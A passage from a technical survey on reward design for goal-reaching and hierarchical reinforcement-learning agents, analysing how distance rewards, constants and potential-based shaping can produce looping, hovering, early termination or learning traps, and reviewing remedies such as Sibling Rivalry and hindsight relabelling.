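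Designers can also restrict what the robot does near the goal. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) uses a reward term to discourage its wheeled robot from steering back and forth there. During training, a separate rule slows the robot's turning once it is close to the goal and nearly facing the right way, and during evaluation the rule stops the turning altogether. This probably makes the arrival steadier, but the evaluation then tests the policy and the rule together, so it can't show whether the policy itself has learned to stop turning.

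An agent can collect reward by staying in place even when it is not near a goal. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions to a challenge in which a simulated skeleton had to walk at a requested velocity. One team found that the original reward penalised standing still so lightly that its agents settled for doing that. The team multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, so that standing still scored slightly below zero while walking at the right velocity still earned 10. Its other additions to the reward were also penalties, because the agent had pursued "fake rewards" in trials with positive bonuses.

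Using only penalties is a reasonable defence against looping and hovering, since the robot has no positive reward to collect. But if most steps are penalised, the robot can also reduce its total penalty by taking fewer steps.

### Ending the episode early

After each step, HIRO gives its worker a reward equal to minus the remaining distance to the goal. Without discounting, a robot that starts at distance 10 and walks one unit per step to the goal receives −(9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0) = −45 in total. If a fall ends the episode, a robot that falls on its first step, still at distance 10, receives −10, which is a higher total than it would get for reaching the goal. Discounting makes little difference, because the walk's total is still −43.8.

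From distance $d$, the agent loses $d(d-1)/2$ in reward by walking and $d$ by falling, so it loses less by falling when $d$ is above 3. The designer can add a penalty for falling, but it has to be larger than $d(d-3)/2$, which is 35 from distance 10 and 4,850 from distance 100. A penalty that was large enough in a small room may therefore be far too small in a big one.

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this problem in a two-level agent. Their paper is mainly about training the manager to take the worker's reward into account. One of their tasks, Bipedal Soccer, has a two-legged robot walk to a ball and dribble it to a target. An episode lasts up to 512 steps but ends early if the robot falls, which happened often. For this task, they added a constant to HIRO's formula:

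$$r_t = \lVert g_{\max} - g_{\min} \rVert_2 - \lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

Here $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values that the manager may request for each of 14 coordinates, such as the robot's height, its velocity and the positions of its feet. With the ranges in the paper, the constant is about 12.3. A new subgoal is at most about 6.3 away, so a worker that only stays upright starts with a reward of at least 6 per step. A worker that falls gets 0 for that step and loses all later reward.

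According to Kreidieh and colleagues, the constant was meant to make the worker lose reward when an episode ended early. They kept the task reward positive for the same reason. A fall also ended the episode in Ant Gather, another of their tasks, but they specified the constant only for Bipedal Soccer. Their experiments compare training methods and don't measure how much the constant itself helped, so the case for it rests mostly on arithmetic.

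Without a discount, adding a constant $K$ to every step adds $K$ times the length of the episode to the return. This doesn't affect which behaviour is best if all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it rewards the robot for making them longer. With $K = 10$, the robot at distance 10 now earns 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 for the walk and 0 for the immediate fall.

Hovering becomes a problem again if arrival also ends the episode. The robot can earn 45 by walking nine steps to distance 1, then 9 per step by waiting there. With a limit of 100 steps, it collects 864, compared with 55 for finishing. A smaller constant doesn't solve this. Walking to the goal earns more than falling only if $10K - 45$ is more than $K - 10$, so $K$ must be above 3.9. But each step of waiting at distance 1 earns $K - 1$, so the robot gains by waiting whenever $K$ is above 1. No constant can therefore prevent both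 failures in this example when the time limit is long. Letting the episode continue after arrival prevents both. The robot then earns 55 on the way and 10 at each of the 90 remaining steps, for a total of 955.

Bipedal Soccer seems to be safe from hovering for that reason. The early endings that Kreidieh and colleagues list are falls, and a worker that has reached its subgoal can keep earning 12.3 per step. If a designer copied the constant but ended the worker's attempt on arrival, the worker could earn more by hovering. Standing one unit from the subgoal for ten steps would return about 108, and finishing at once would return 12.3, unless the rewards for the next subgoal counted towards the same return.

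### Which designs are exposed

The last column of the table gives the shortest time limit at which the failure earns more reward than finishing the task immediately, calculated from the distances and rewards in the examples above.

| Reward at each step | What ends the episode early | Failure | Shortest time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for approaching, zero for retreating | Any rule | Looping | 29 steps |
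| Positive for approaching, equally negative for retreating | Any rule | None of the three | – |
| Positive for nearness | Arrival | Hovering | 25 steps |
| Large constant minus distance | Arrival | Hovering | 11 steps |
| Positive for nearness, or large constant minus distance | A fall, or nothing | None of the three | – |
| Minus distance | A fall | Ending early | 2 steps |
| Minus distance | Arrival, or nothing | None of the three | – |

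For a worker, the relevant time limit may be much shorter than the episode. Suppose it keeps each subgoal for ten steps and its training ignores any reward after that. Looping and hovering for $1/(1+d)$ are then worth about 4.8 each, well below the 12.8 and 11 for finishing. A short subgoal interval doesn't protect against falling over, which benefits the worker within two steps. If the worker's training also counts rewards from later subgoals, the time limit is effectively long again, and looping and hovering may be worth more than finishing.

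## Potential-based shaping and the limits of its guarantee

Potential-based shaping removes the small profit that looping still makes when the designer subtracts 1 for each step away from the goal. The designer gives every state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and for each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ adds this shaping reward to the task reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

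The discount $\gamma$ must be the one the agent trains with. For a goal-distance reward, the obvious potential is minus the distance, which rises to zero as the robot reaches the goal.

### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose an attempt passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left( \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

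The robot gains $\gamma^t \Phi(s_t)$ on arriving at each state between the first and the last, and loses the same amount on leaving, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum). The last term, $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$, tends to zero if the attempt never ends and the potentials are bounded, and it is zero if the attempt ends at a goal with potential zero. In both cases only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The robot's actions can't change where it started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

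In the looping example, the robot starts at distance 3 with a discount of 0.99. The potential is minus the distance, so a step from 3 to 2 gives a reward of 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and the step back gives −0.97. Repeating these two steps forever gives a discounted total of 3. Walking straight to the goal gives 1.02, 1.01 and 1, which also total 3 after discounting. Standing still gives 0.03 per step, which again totals 3 over unlimited time. With the prize of 10 added, the return is 12.8 for walking straight to the goal and 3 for never reaching it. Any positive prize would make reaching the goal the better choice, whereas with the one-sided bonus the prize had to be about 49.

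Since the shift is the same for every policy, a near-optimal policy still falls short of the best one by the same margin. Klassen lists the extra conditions for a discount of exactly 1. The environment must have a final state that the agent cannot leave and that yields no further reward, every policy must eventually reach that state, and the state's potential must be zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a shaping reward of any other form may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer can assume something more about the environment. A bonus that doesn't cancel must favour one action over another somewhere, and one can always construct an environment and a task reward in which that bias determines the choice. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state that the converse applies when the rule for moving between states could be anything. A designer who knows the environment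 can therefore use some other bonuses without changing which policy is best. In the robot-and-door table, a reach reward with weight 0.01 wasn't potential-based, and finishing still scored highest. But confirming this required a calculation for each policy, which few real environments allow.

This is consistent with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues on hackable proxies, which makes an exception for rewards that rank all policies in the same order. Potential-based shaping falls under this exception because adding it to the task reward leaves the ranking unchanged. All the information about which policy is better still has to come from the task reward, so the designer must be able to measure the task during training.

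### An initial guess in disguise

If the shaping reward can't change which policy is best, it can only help by changing how learning gets there. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out what it changes. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimated returns for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves one entry some way towards a new target. With shaping, the gap between the target and the old entry is

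$$r + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Grouping $\Phi(s')$ with $Q(s', a')$ and $\Phi(s)$ with $Q(s,a)$ gives the gap for a learner that gets no shaping reward but whose table started higher by $\Phi(s)$ in every state. Given the same experiences, the two learners change their tables by identical amounts throughout training. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between the entries for a state. Nearly all common rules meet this condition, including taking the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one occasionally.

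A potential is thus a first guess at the value of each state. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be each state's true value under the best policy, which would make the shaped values zero everywhere. In the 1999 experiments by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a square grid with a reward of -1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was minus the grid distance divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward still to come. In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential also rose with each flag. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can substantially shorten learning.

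For an agent that stores its Q-values in a small table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial Q-values from the potential function instead of adding shaping rewards. This is harder with continuous states, which is one reason shaping rewards may still be useful in robotics.

### Learning traps remain

Wiewiora warns that in tasks with a goal to find, a learner whose initial value estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal for the first time. If the estimates are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial, because the learner tries other actions when results fall short of its estimates.

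Minus the distance underestimates a state's value whenever success brings a positive reward. If the robot is at distance 1 with a wall between it and the goal, standing still gives a shaping reward of 0.01 per step, while stepping back gives −0.98. If the way round the wall first leads out to distance 6, five steps of retreat bring the shaping total to about −4.7. The robot would recover all of this on the way to the goal and receive the reward for success as well, so the detour is the best policy, as the theorem guarantees. Until the robot has completed the detour once, however, its experience discourages retreating, and the guarantee does not prevent it from getting trapped this way while learning.

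Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, found a similar problem in Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A weak car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to reach a flag on the other. The task reward is −1 per step for up to 200 steps. When they also rewarded the car for its displacement from the lowest point, in either direction, it climbed higher early in training but ended up avoiding the flag to keep collecting the bonus. Using the displacement as a potential removed this wrong optimum but did not help the car learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the higher the car climbed, the more negative its shaping rewards became when it rolled back, which it has to do to build up speed.

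### When the attempt ends

The cancellation also relies on the last potential term vanishing. But real training attempts stop at a time limit, after a fall, or at one of several goals, which leaves $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ in the return. Since the agent's actions influence where it ends up, this term can change the best policy.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent one step from both, in a state with potential zero, earns $1000\gamma$ for reaching the wrong one and $100 + 10\gamma$ for reaching the right one. It prefers the wrong one whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically every discount factor in use.

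Even a potential that is the same everywhere can do harm. Suppose it is 200 in every state, including those where an attempt ends. A robot that falls on its first step gets a shaping total of 200 × 0.99 − 200 = −2. A robot that takes ten steps to the goal gets a shaping total of about −19, and the prize of 10, after discounting, raises its return only to about −10. The robot does better by falling, even though the potential contains no information about the environment.

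Grześ's remedy is to treat the potential as zero in whichever state an attempt ends, while keeping that state's normal potential in attempts that only pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this fails because the same difference in potential can build up one step sooner.

Setting the last potential to zero restores the theorem but creates some strange rewards. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a robot that falls at distance 10 moves from potential −10 to potential 0 and collects 10 at once. Walking to the goal earns the same 10 in small portions, plus the reward for reaching the goal, so walking is still better overall. But a robot that has never reached the goal has no experience of that extra reward, so falling looks like an excellent move. Some early training will probably go into unlearning this.

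### When the subgoal changes

For a hierarchical agent, the potential depends on the subgoal as well as the state. Write it as $\Phi(s, g) = -\lVert s - g \rVert$, where $g$ is now the target position itself. The natural way to program the shaping reward is to use the current subgoal at both ends of the step:

$$F_t = \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}, g_t) - \Phi(s_t, g_t)$$

While the subgoal stays the same, everything cancels as before. When the manager replaces $g_{t-1}$ with $g_t$, the robot has arrived in $s_t$ under the old subgoal and leaves it under the new one, so the two potentials no longer match. The sum over the whole attempt becomes

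$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N, g_{N-1}) - \Phi(s_0, g_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left( \Phi(s_t, g_{t-1}) - \Phi(s_t, g_t) \right)$$

Each change of subgoal adds to the total shaping reward the distance to the new subgoal minus the distance to the old one. A robot that reaches a subgoal and is immediately given another 5 cells away gains 5 − 0 = 5, before discounting.

Whichever level controls the subgoals can collect this residue repeatedly. If the manager alternates between two subgoals 5 cells apart and the worker shuttles between them, each five-step leg is worth 5 when discounted to its start. The whole series is then worth 5/(1 − 0.99⁵), or about 102, which is ten times the reward for finishing the task, yet each leg looks like good work on its own. A manager that shares in the worker's reward has a strong incentive to continue the cycle. So does a worker that can influence which subgoal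 comes next, for example by reaching the current one early.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, provide the repair, although they wrote about potentials that change during learning in general. The rule is to evaluate each potential at the moment the agent visits the state, so that arriving and leaving involve the same number:

$$F_t = \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t, g_t)$$

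The reward for the last step of each leg is now 0.99 × (−5) + 1 = −3.95 instead of 1, because the robot arrives with 5 new cells ahead of it. The shuttling robot receives 5 in total, however long it continues, and so does a robot that stays put. Devlin and Kudenko's proof uses the same telescoping sum, with a time attached to each potential. It doesn't require the potentials to converge before the agent does, which some earlier researchers had thought necessary. They also show that Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because an initial table can't account for later changes in the potential.

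The guarantee of potential-based shaping holds for an agent that receives its subgoals from elsewhere. It may fail for a manager that trains on the same shaping reward, because the manager's own action sets the potential. If the manager's return counts only rewards received after it chooses $g_t$, that return contains the term $-\Phi(s_t, g_t)$, which is larger for more distant subgoals. HIRO's manager trains on the task reward alone, so it avoids this problem. A manager that also considers the worker's reward, such as the one in Kreidieh and colleagues' work, would need a separate check.

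### A worker with no task reward

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policies of the reward it is added to, but HIRO's worker has only its goal-distance reward. If such a worker trains purely on potential-based shaping over an unlimited time, all its policies are equally good, and the robot at distance 3 receives a total of 3 whether it walks to the goal, loops or stands still. The less exact version, which gives 1 for a step nearer and −1 for a step away, breaks the theorem but works better as a worker's only reward, because it gives a total of about 2.97 for walking to the goal, 0.5 for looping and 0 for standing still.

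Over a limited interval, the last potential gives the worker a reason to move. With ten steps per subgoal, a robot that starts at distance 3, reaches the subgoal and stays there collects 3, while one that stands still collects 3 − 0.904 × 3, or about 0.3. Setting the last potential to zero, as Grześ recommends, would remove this difference. Because the worker has no task reward, its entire incentive comes from the leftover term that distorts an agent that has one.

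A designer can give the worker its own sparse reward, such as 1 for reaching the subgoal, and add the shaping to that. The theorem then applies, so the shaping can't make the worker prefer to hover just short of the subgoal. But the theorem only guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies for the subgoal reward. A worker following one of those policies will still pursue the subgoal, even if it is useless or harmful to the task.

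The guarantee is weaker still when several agents learn at once. Potential-based shaping then preserves the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, but Devlin and Kudenko stress that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. In a coordination game that Grześ discusses, two agents can settle on an outcome worth 10 or a safer one worth 9, and they lose 10 if they fail to coordinate on the way to the first. Shaping might move them from either outcome to the other, and a non-zero final potential can even create a new equilibrium. The parallel with a manager and a worker isn't exact, because they act on different timescales and have different rewards, but shaping the worker may still change the pair's final behaviour.

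### Bonuses that depend on the past

Many bonuses cannot be written as a potential over states, because they depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a common exploration bonus gives a reward of $\alpha/n$ on the $n$th visit to a place within an attempt, where $\alpha$ is a weight, so the bonus shrinks with each visit.

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting any reward on a step into potential-based form by learning a potential over states and actions. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this method does not always preserve the best policy. Behboudian's group instead reduced the weight of the bonus to zero during training. Once the weight reaches zero, the bonus can no longer change which policy is best, but the agent gets little or no help from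 it for part of training.

Forbes and colleagues leave the bonus $F_t$ as it is until the last step of the attempt, $N-1$, and then take everything back:

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{n+1-N} F_n$$

The negative powers of $\gamma$ act like interest on the earlier bonuses. If an agent collects bonuses of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on its first three steps and the attempt ends with the fourth, the deduction is about 1.88, slightly more than the 1.83 it received, which makes the discounted total exactly zero. Forbes and colleagues call this potential-based intrinsic motivation, where "intrinsic motivation" usually means bonuses that come from the agent's own experience and not from the task.

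The proof assumes that the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions. From any step onward, future bonuses cancel with their later subtraction, leaving only the subtraction of earlier bonuses, which the agent can no longer affect. Most exploration bonuses satisfy this assumption. The main exception is empowerment, which rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions have a large influence.

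A bonus that totals zero can still help because the deduction that cancels it comes late, and the agent follows the bonus before it has learned about the deduction. But if the deduction is long delayed and the bonuses are always positive, the last step brings a large deduction, and the agent may conclude that places near the end of an attempt, including the goal, are bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that first subtracts the average bonus, so that the bonus is not negative on average at either the ordinary steps or the last one.

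In a sequel, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, let the designer choose when the agent repays:

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^{i-t}\, m_{t,i}\, F_i$$

The number $m_{t,i}$ is the share of the bonus from step $i$ that is subtracted from the agent's reward at step $t$. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and none may be subtracted before the agent receives the bonus. Subtracting every bonus at the end gives the original method, and subtracting each bonus at the step where it is given cancels it. Forbes and colleagues prove that this family, which they call generalised reward matching, contains an equivalent of every potential-based shaping reward that meets their condition for preserving the best policies.

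Their main test is DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 area in front of it, and the task reward is 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise. The exploration bonus gives the agent an incentive to delay. With $\alpha = 0.025$ and a discount of $\gamma = 0.995$, waiting one step reduces the task return by at most 0.005, while a second visit to the same cell adds a bonus of 0.0125. The table gives the number of training steps, in millions, until the agent reliably reached the goal, and the average length of an attempt after that. All runs used this discount and had 10 million training steps.

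| Exploration bonus | Training steps, α = 0.02 | Attempt length | Training steps, α = 0.025 | Attempt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Failed | 634.8 | Failed | 634.8 |
| Never repaid | 2.88 | 60.5 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Failed | 635.9 | Failed | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.67 | 51.8 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.17 | 37.6 | 1.18 | 37.6 |
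| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.50 | 37.1 | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | Failed | 634.5 | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 2.62 | 36.3 | 1.67 | 37.5 |

When the bonus is never deducted, the agent dawdles for about 25 steps per attempt, and most of the versions that deduct it later fix this. All six versions with deductions have the same guarantee, but their results range from the best in the table to complete failure. The version that deducts the bonus at the end, with the average subtracted, leaves the agent at about 51 steps when a policy of about 36 exists, so training stopped well short of the optimum that the theorem preserves. The standard deviations that Forbes and colleagues report come from 16 parallel processes, so they give little idea of how much the results would vary between training runs.

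In tests with a weaker bonus and a discount of 0.99, an agent given no bonus also learned the task, in 2.95 million steps. A bonus that was never cancelled cut this to 1.46 million, and the original method, with the average subtracted, cut it to 1.67 million. Forbes and colleagues think that in easy settings the agent may learn about the cancellation before it has solved the task. They have no general rule for choosing how long to delay the cancellation.

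They also tried a harder kind of bonus in Cliff Walking, where an agent must walk along a cliff edge to a goal. The bonus, random network distillation, rewards the agent for reaching states that a neural network predicts badly. With this bonus alone, the agent never learned to reach the goal. When the bonus was later taken back and the average subtracted, the agent did as well as one with no bonus, which was the best result that could be hoped for in such a small environment. In a version 50 cells long, agents whose bonus was taken back got a significantly higher return than agents with no bonus, but none of the agents found a stable policy, and on average they still fell off the cliff.

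### Potentials over what the agent has learned

Lidayan and colleagues object to making an agent repay at the end of each attempt. Some bonuses stand for the value of information, and what an agent learned in one attempt is still useful in the next. They define the potential over the agent's whole training history $h_t$, meaning every state, action and reward so far:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma \phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

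If the potential depends on what the agent knows, it can rise when the agent learns something, even if the agent stays in the same place. A simple example of such a potential is the number of different states visited so far. This is ordinary potential-based shaping in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a larger problem whose states include what the agent knows. A policy in this larger problem is a complete learning algorithm.

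Lidayan and colleagues' stronger result concerns meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm trains a learning algorithm on many environments. If only the outer algorithm receives the shaping reward, the best learner with shaping is also the best learner without it. As in the 1999 theorem, no other form of shaping can guarantee this for every problem.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this with pairs of slot machines. In each pair, one machine paid out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the learner had ten pulls. Without shaping, the outer algorithm at first produced learners that tried both machines too often. The researchers then set the potential to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. Good learners emerged sooner, and training still converged on the best strategy. Using the same count directly as a bonus produced learners that stuck with the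 first machine to pay out, even when it was the bad one, and these never reached the best result. The findings are averages over ten runs.

The second result covers the ordinary case of one agent in one environment, but it needs more assumptions. The potential must have an upper limit and must never fall during training. Over any one attempt, the shaping rewards cancel except for the potential at the end. Under these assumptions, the amount that any policy could still add to that potential shrinks towards zero, so the policy with the highest shaped return eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best one for the task. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and until then the bonus can still favour the wrong policy.

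With 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10, the number of different levers tried worked well as a potential. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the right one. A bonus for variety in the last ten pulls kept the agent switching between the right lever and others. In Mountain Car, where the car's current displacement had failed as a potential, Lidayan and colleagues used a smoothed version of the largest displacement so far in training. The car is no longer penalised for rolling back, because this doesn't lower the largest displacement. Over ten runs, the car learned to reach the flag sooner than without shaping, and it did not learn to avoid the flag.

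A similar potential for a goal-distance reward would be the negative of the smallest distance to the goal reached so far in training. Looping or hovering would not raise this potential, because neither brings the agent closer than it has already been. For a worker, however, each subgoal would need its own record of the smallest distance. If the potential reset to a low value each time the manager issued a new subgoal, it would violate the condition that it never falls.

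## Distances that misjudge progress

Most examples so far put the robot on a line or in an open room, where a smaller distance means fewer steps to go. When there are walls or ledges, a smaller distance may not mean fewer steps. A robot can then fail on a distance reward without looping, hovering or ending the episode early.

### A corridor shaped like a U

A robot starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (0, 2). A wall runs between the two points, and the only route around it goes through x = 4. The straight-line distance is 2, but the route takes ten steps: four out, two across and four back. After each step, the robot receives a reward equal to minus its straight-line distance from the goal, as HIRO's worker does. Rewards are undiscounted, and a robot that has arrived can stay at the goal, where it receives 0 per step.

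Standing still earns a reward of −2 per step. On the route, the distance first grows to 2.2, 2.8, 3.6 and 4.5, and doesn't fall below 2 until the ninth step. The table gives the total reward after different numbers of steps. In the last two columns, the distance is the number of steps left on the route instead of the straight-line distance.

| Steps taken | Standing still, straight line | Route, straight line | Standing still, steps left | Route, steps left |
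|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −8 | −13.1 | −40 | −30 |
| 10 | −20 | −27.3 | −100 | −45 |
| 13 | −26 | −27.3 | −130 | −45 |
| 14 | −28 | −27.3 | −140 | −45 |

With straight-line distance, following the route earns more reward than standing by the wall only if the worker keeps each subgoal for at least 14 steps (15 with a discount of 0.99). A worker with a 20-step interval is therefore in a learning trap, since the route scores highest but every short excursion along it loses reward. A worker with a 10-step interval has a wrong optimum, because standing by the wall is its best policy. A short interval made looping and hovering harmless in the earlier examples, but a designer who shortens it for that reason may make standing by the wall optimal.

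Rewarding the change in distance works somewhat better. Standing still earns nothing, and the route's total reward is positive from the ninth step, but its first four steps still lose reward. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) uses this reward in a G-shaped maze where the agent must first move away from the goal. The paper describes the result as a hard-to-escape local optimum, which is a policy that scores better than any slightly different one.

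A good manager could prevent this problem for the worker. If it issues the subgoals (4, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 2) in turn, each leg is straight and the worker's distance is correct throughout. But the manager still has to learn that (4, 0) is a good choice, and if its own reward is the distance to the final goal, it has the same problem.

### A distance reward that never succeeded

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, tested a distance reward in two mazes, one of them with a two-level agent. The reward depends only on the state $s$ in which an attempt ends:

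$$\tilde r(s, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s, g) \le \delta \\ -d(s, g) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the straight-line distance to the goal $g$, and $\delta$ is how close counts as success. A failed attempt always scores below zero and a successful one scores 1, with no discounting. The reward therefore has no wrong optimum, so an agent that keeps failing under it is either in a learning trap or under-trained.

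The first maze is a 10 × 10 grid of unit squares, with exactly one path between any two squares. A point starts near the bottom left and has 50 steps to get within 0.15 units of a goal near the top right. It observes its own coordinates and the goal's, but not the walls. Trott and colleagues trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps towards whatever has recently scored well. Over five runs, the point consistently learned to go to a corridor at the top of the maze that is close to the goal but doesn't lead there, and it never reached the goal.

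The second maze is U-shaped, and the agent is a simulated ant like HIRO's. The manager issues a subgoal every 20 steps, at most 5 units away in each coordinate, and an attempt lasts up to 500 steps. In every condition, the worker trained with PPO on its distance to the subgoal. Only the manager's training differed, so the experiment tests distance as a manager's reward. With the naive distance reward, the ant did not reach the goal in any of the five runs.

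HIRO's manager also trains on straight-line distance, yet HIRO reached 99% in its own U-shaped maze. One likely reason is that HIRO's training goals came from all over the maze, while Trott and colleagues placed every goal at the far end. They note that a broad spread of goals makes the problem considerably easier, because the agent can learn from easy goals along the way. They left out those easy goals on purpose, since a real task may not supply them. The algorithms also differ, and HIRO's manager gets its distance reward throughout the attempt, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goals.

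A distance reward can trap an agent even when reaching the goal requires no detour. In another task, the agent moves around a 13 × 13 grid and switches pixels on or off to copy a picture. The distance is the number of wrong pixels, so each correct switch reduces it. But an untrained agent switches pixels more or less at random, and most of its switches make the picture worse, so it soon learns never to switch any. In a Minecraft building task, an agent trained with the same reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 attempts.

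### Sibling Rivalry

The remedy that Trott and colleagues propose, Sibling Rivalry, uses the agent's own behaviour to find the trap. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, start and goal. Each attempt then treats the place where the other ended as an "anti-goal", $\bar g$, and earns a reward for being far from it:

$$r'(s, g, \bar g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s, g) \le \delta \\ \min\left[0,\; -d(s, g) + d(s, \bar g)\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

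Next, the algorithm checks which of the two attempts ended closer to the goal. It always trains on the farther one. It trains on the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal, or if the two ended within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of each other. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then updates the policy, and the process repeats with a new pair.

In the U-shaped corridor, suppose $\epsilon$ is zero and one attempt ends at the start, (0, 0), which becomes the other attempt's anti-goal. If the other attempt also ends there, it earns −2. If it ends at (1, 0), it is 2.24 from the goal and 1 from the anti-goal, so it earns −1.24. Ending at (2, 0), (3, 0) or (4, 0) earns −0.83, −0.61 or −0.47. The new reward therefore rises up to the corner, while the naive reward falls from −2 to −4.47 along the same stretch. Once one attempt succeeds, the other's anti-goal is the goal itself, so the two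 distances cancel. A failure then earns 0 and a success 1, as in the original sparse reward.

The same example shows why the closer attempt is a problem. If $\epsilon$ were 1.5, the attempts that ended at (0, 0) and (1, 0) would both be used for training. The attempt that stayed at the start would earn −2 + 1 = −1, more than the −1.24 of the one that moved, so training would teach the robot to stay at the start.

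Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five runs in both mazes, but its weakness is its sensitivity to $\epsilon$. When Trott and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10 in the point maze, low values made the agent explore without settling on the goal, and high values sent it back to the corridor at the top. *Keeping Your Distance* also reports tests in straight corridors and U-shaped mazes of increasing length. In the longest straight corridor, every value they tried worked. In the longest U, where almost every point is farther from the goal than the trap is, success depended strongly on choosing $\epsilon$ carefully. The range of good values shrank as the distance became more misleading, which is when the method would be most useful.

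The method also needs complete attempts in pairs. Identical starting points seem to matter less, since independently drawn ones worked about as well in the two tasks where the researchers tried them. But the two attempts have to end in different places at least some of the time. If the policy has become so predictable that both always end at the same spot, each attempt earns the naive reward and the method has no effect.

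### Turning failures into successes

Another way to avoid the problems of a bad distance is to leave distance out of the reward. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) train a goal-conditioned policy on a reward that depends only on whether it reached the goal. To make learning from this sparse reward possible, they change the goal after the attempt. If the robot set out for (0, 2) and ended at (3, 0), the attempt failed, but it still shows how to reach (3, 0).

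*Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) sets out the procedure. The algorithm stores each attempt with its original goal. It also takes each step of the attempt, picks a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt, substitutes that state for the goal and works out the reward again. In the usual version, according to *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024), 80% of the attempts in each training batch get a new goal in this way. (HIRO's relabelling is different, since it changes the manager's subgoals.)

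Andrychowicz and colleagues used this technique to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects, with success or failure as the only reward. Training didn't work without the relabelling. The resulting policies also completed the task on a physical robot.

The reward can't mislead the robot about walls, but the substitute goals come only from places the robot has already been. A robot that has explored only the first arm of the U becomes good at reaching points there, but its network must extrapolate to a point that is close to the start on the map but takes ten steps to reach. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay* points out that for remote goals, the agent may have only failures to learn from.

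The maze results of Trott and colleagues fit this. With hindsight relabelling, the agent learned to reach the goal in only 1 of 5 runs in the point maze. In the ant maze, 3 of 5 runs eventually found the goal, but none reached a high success rate. With a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for situations it predicts badly, 2 of 5 ant maze runs found the goal. Relabelling worked quickly in the pixel task, because any picture the agent makes by accident is a usable example and nothing like a maze wall separates the pictures it has made from the ones it needs.

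Each method had only five runs, and the methods differed in algorithm as well as reward, because the relabelling agent used an off-policy method and Sibling Rivalry used PPO. The gap between 1 run and 5 is still large enough to take seriously. The ant results are harder to interpret, since Trott and colleagues suspect that off-policy training of a hierarchy caused some of the problems.

### Counting steps instead of metres

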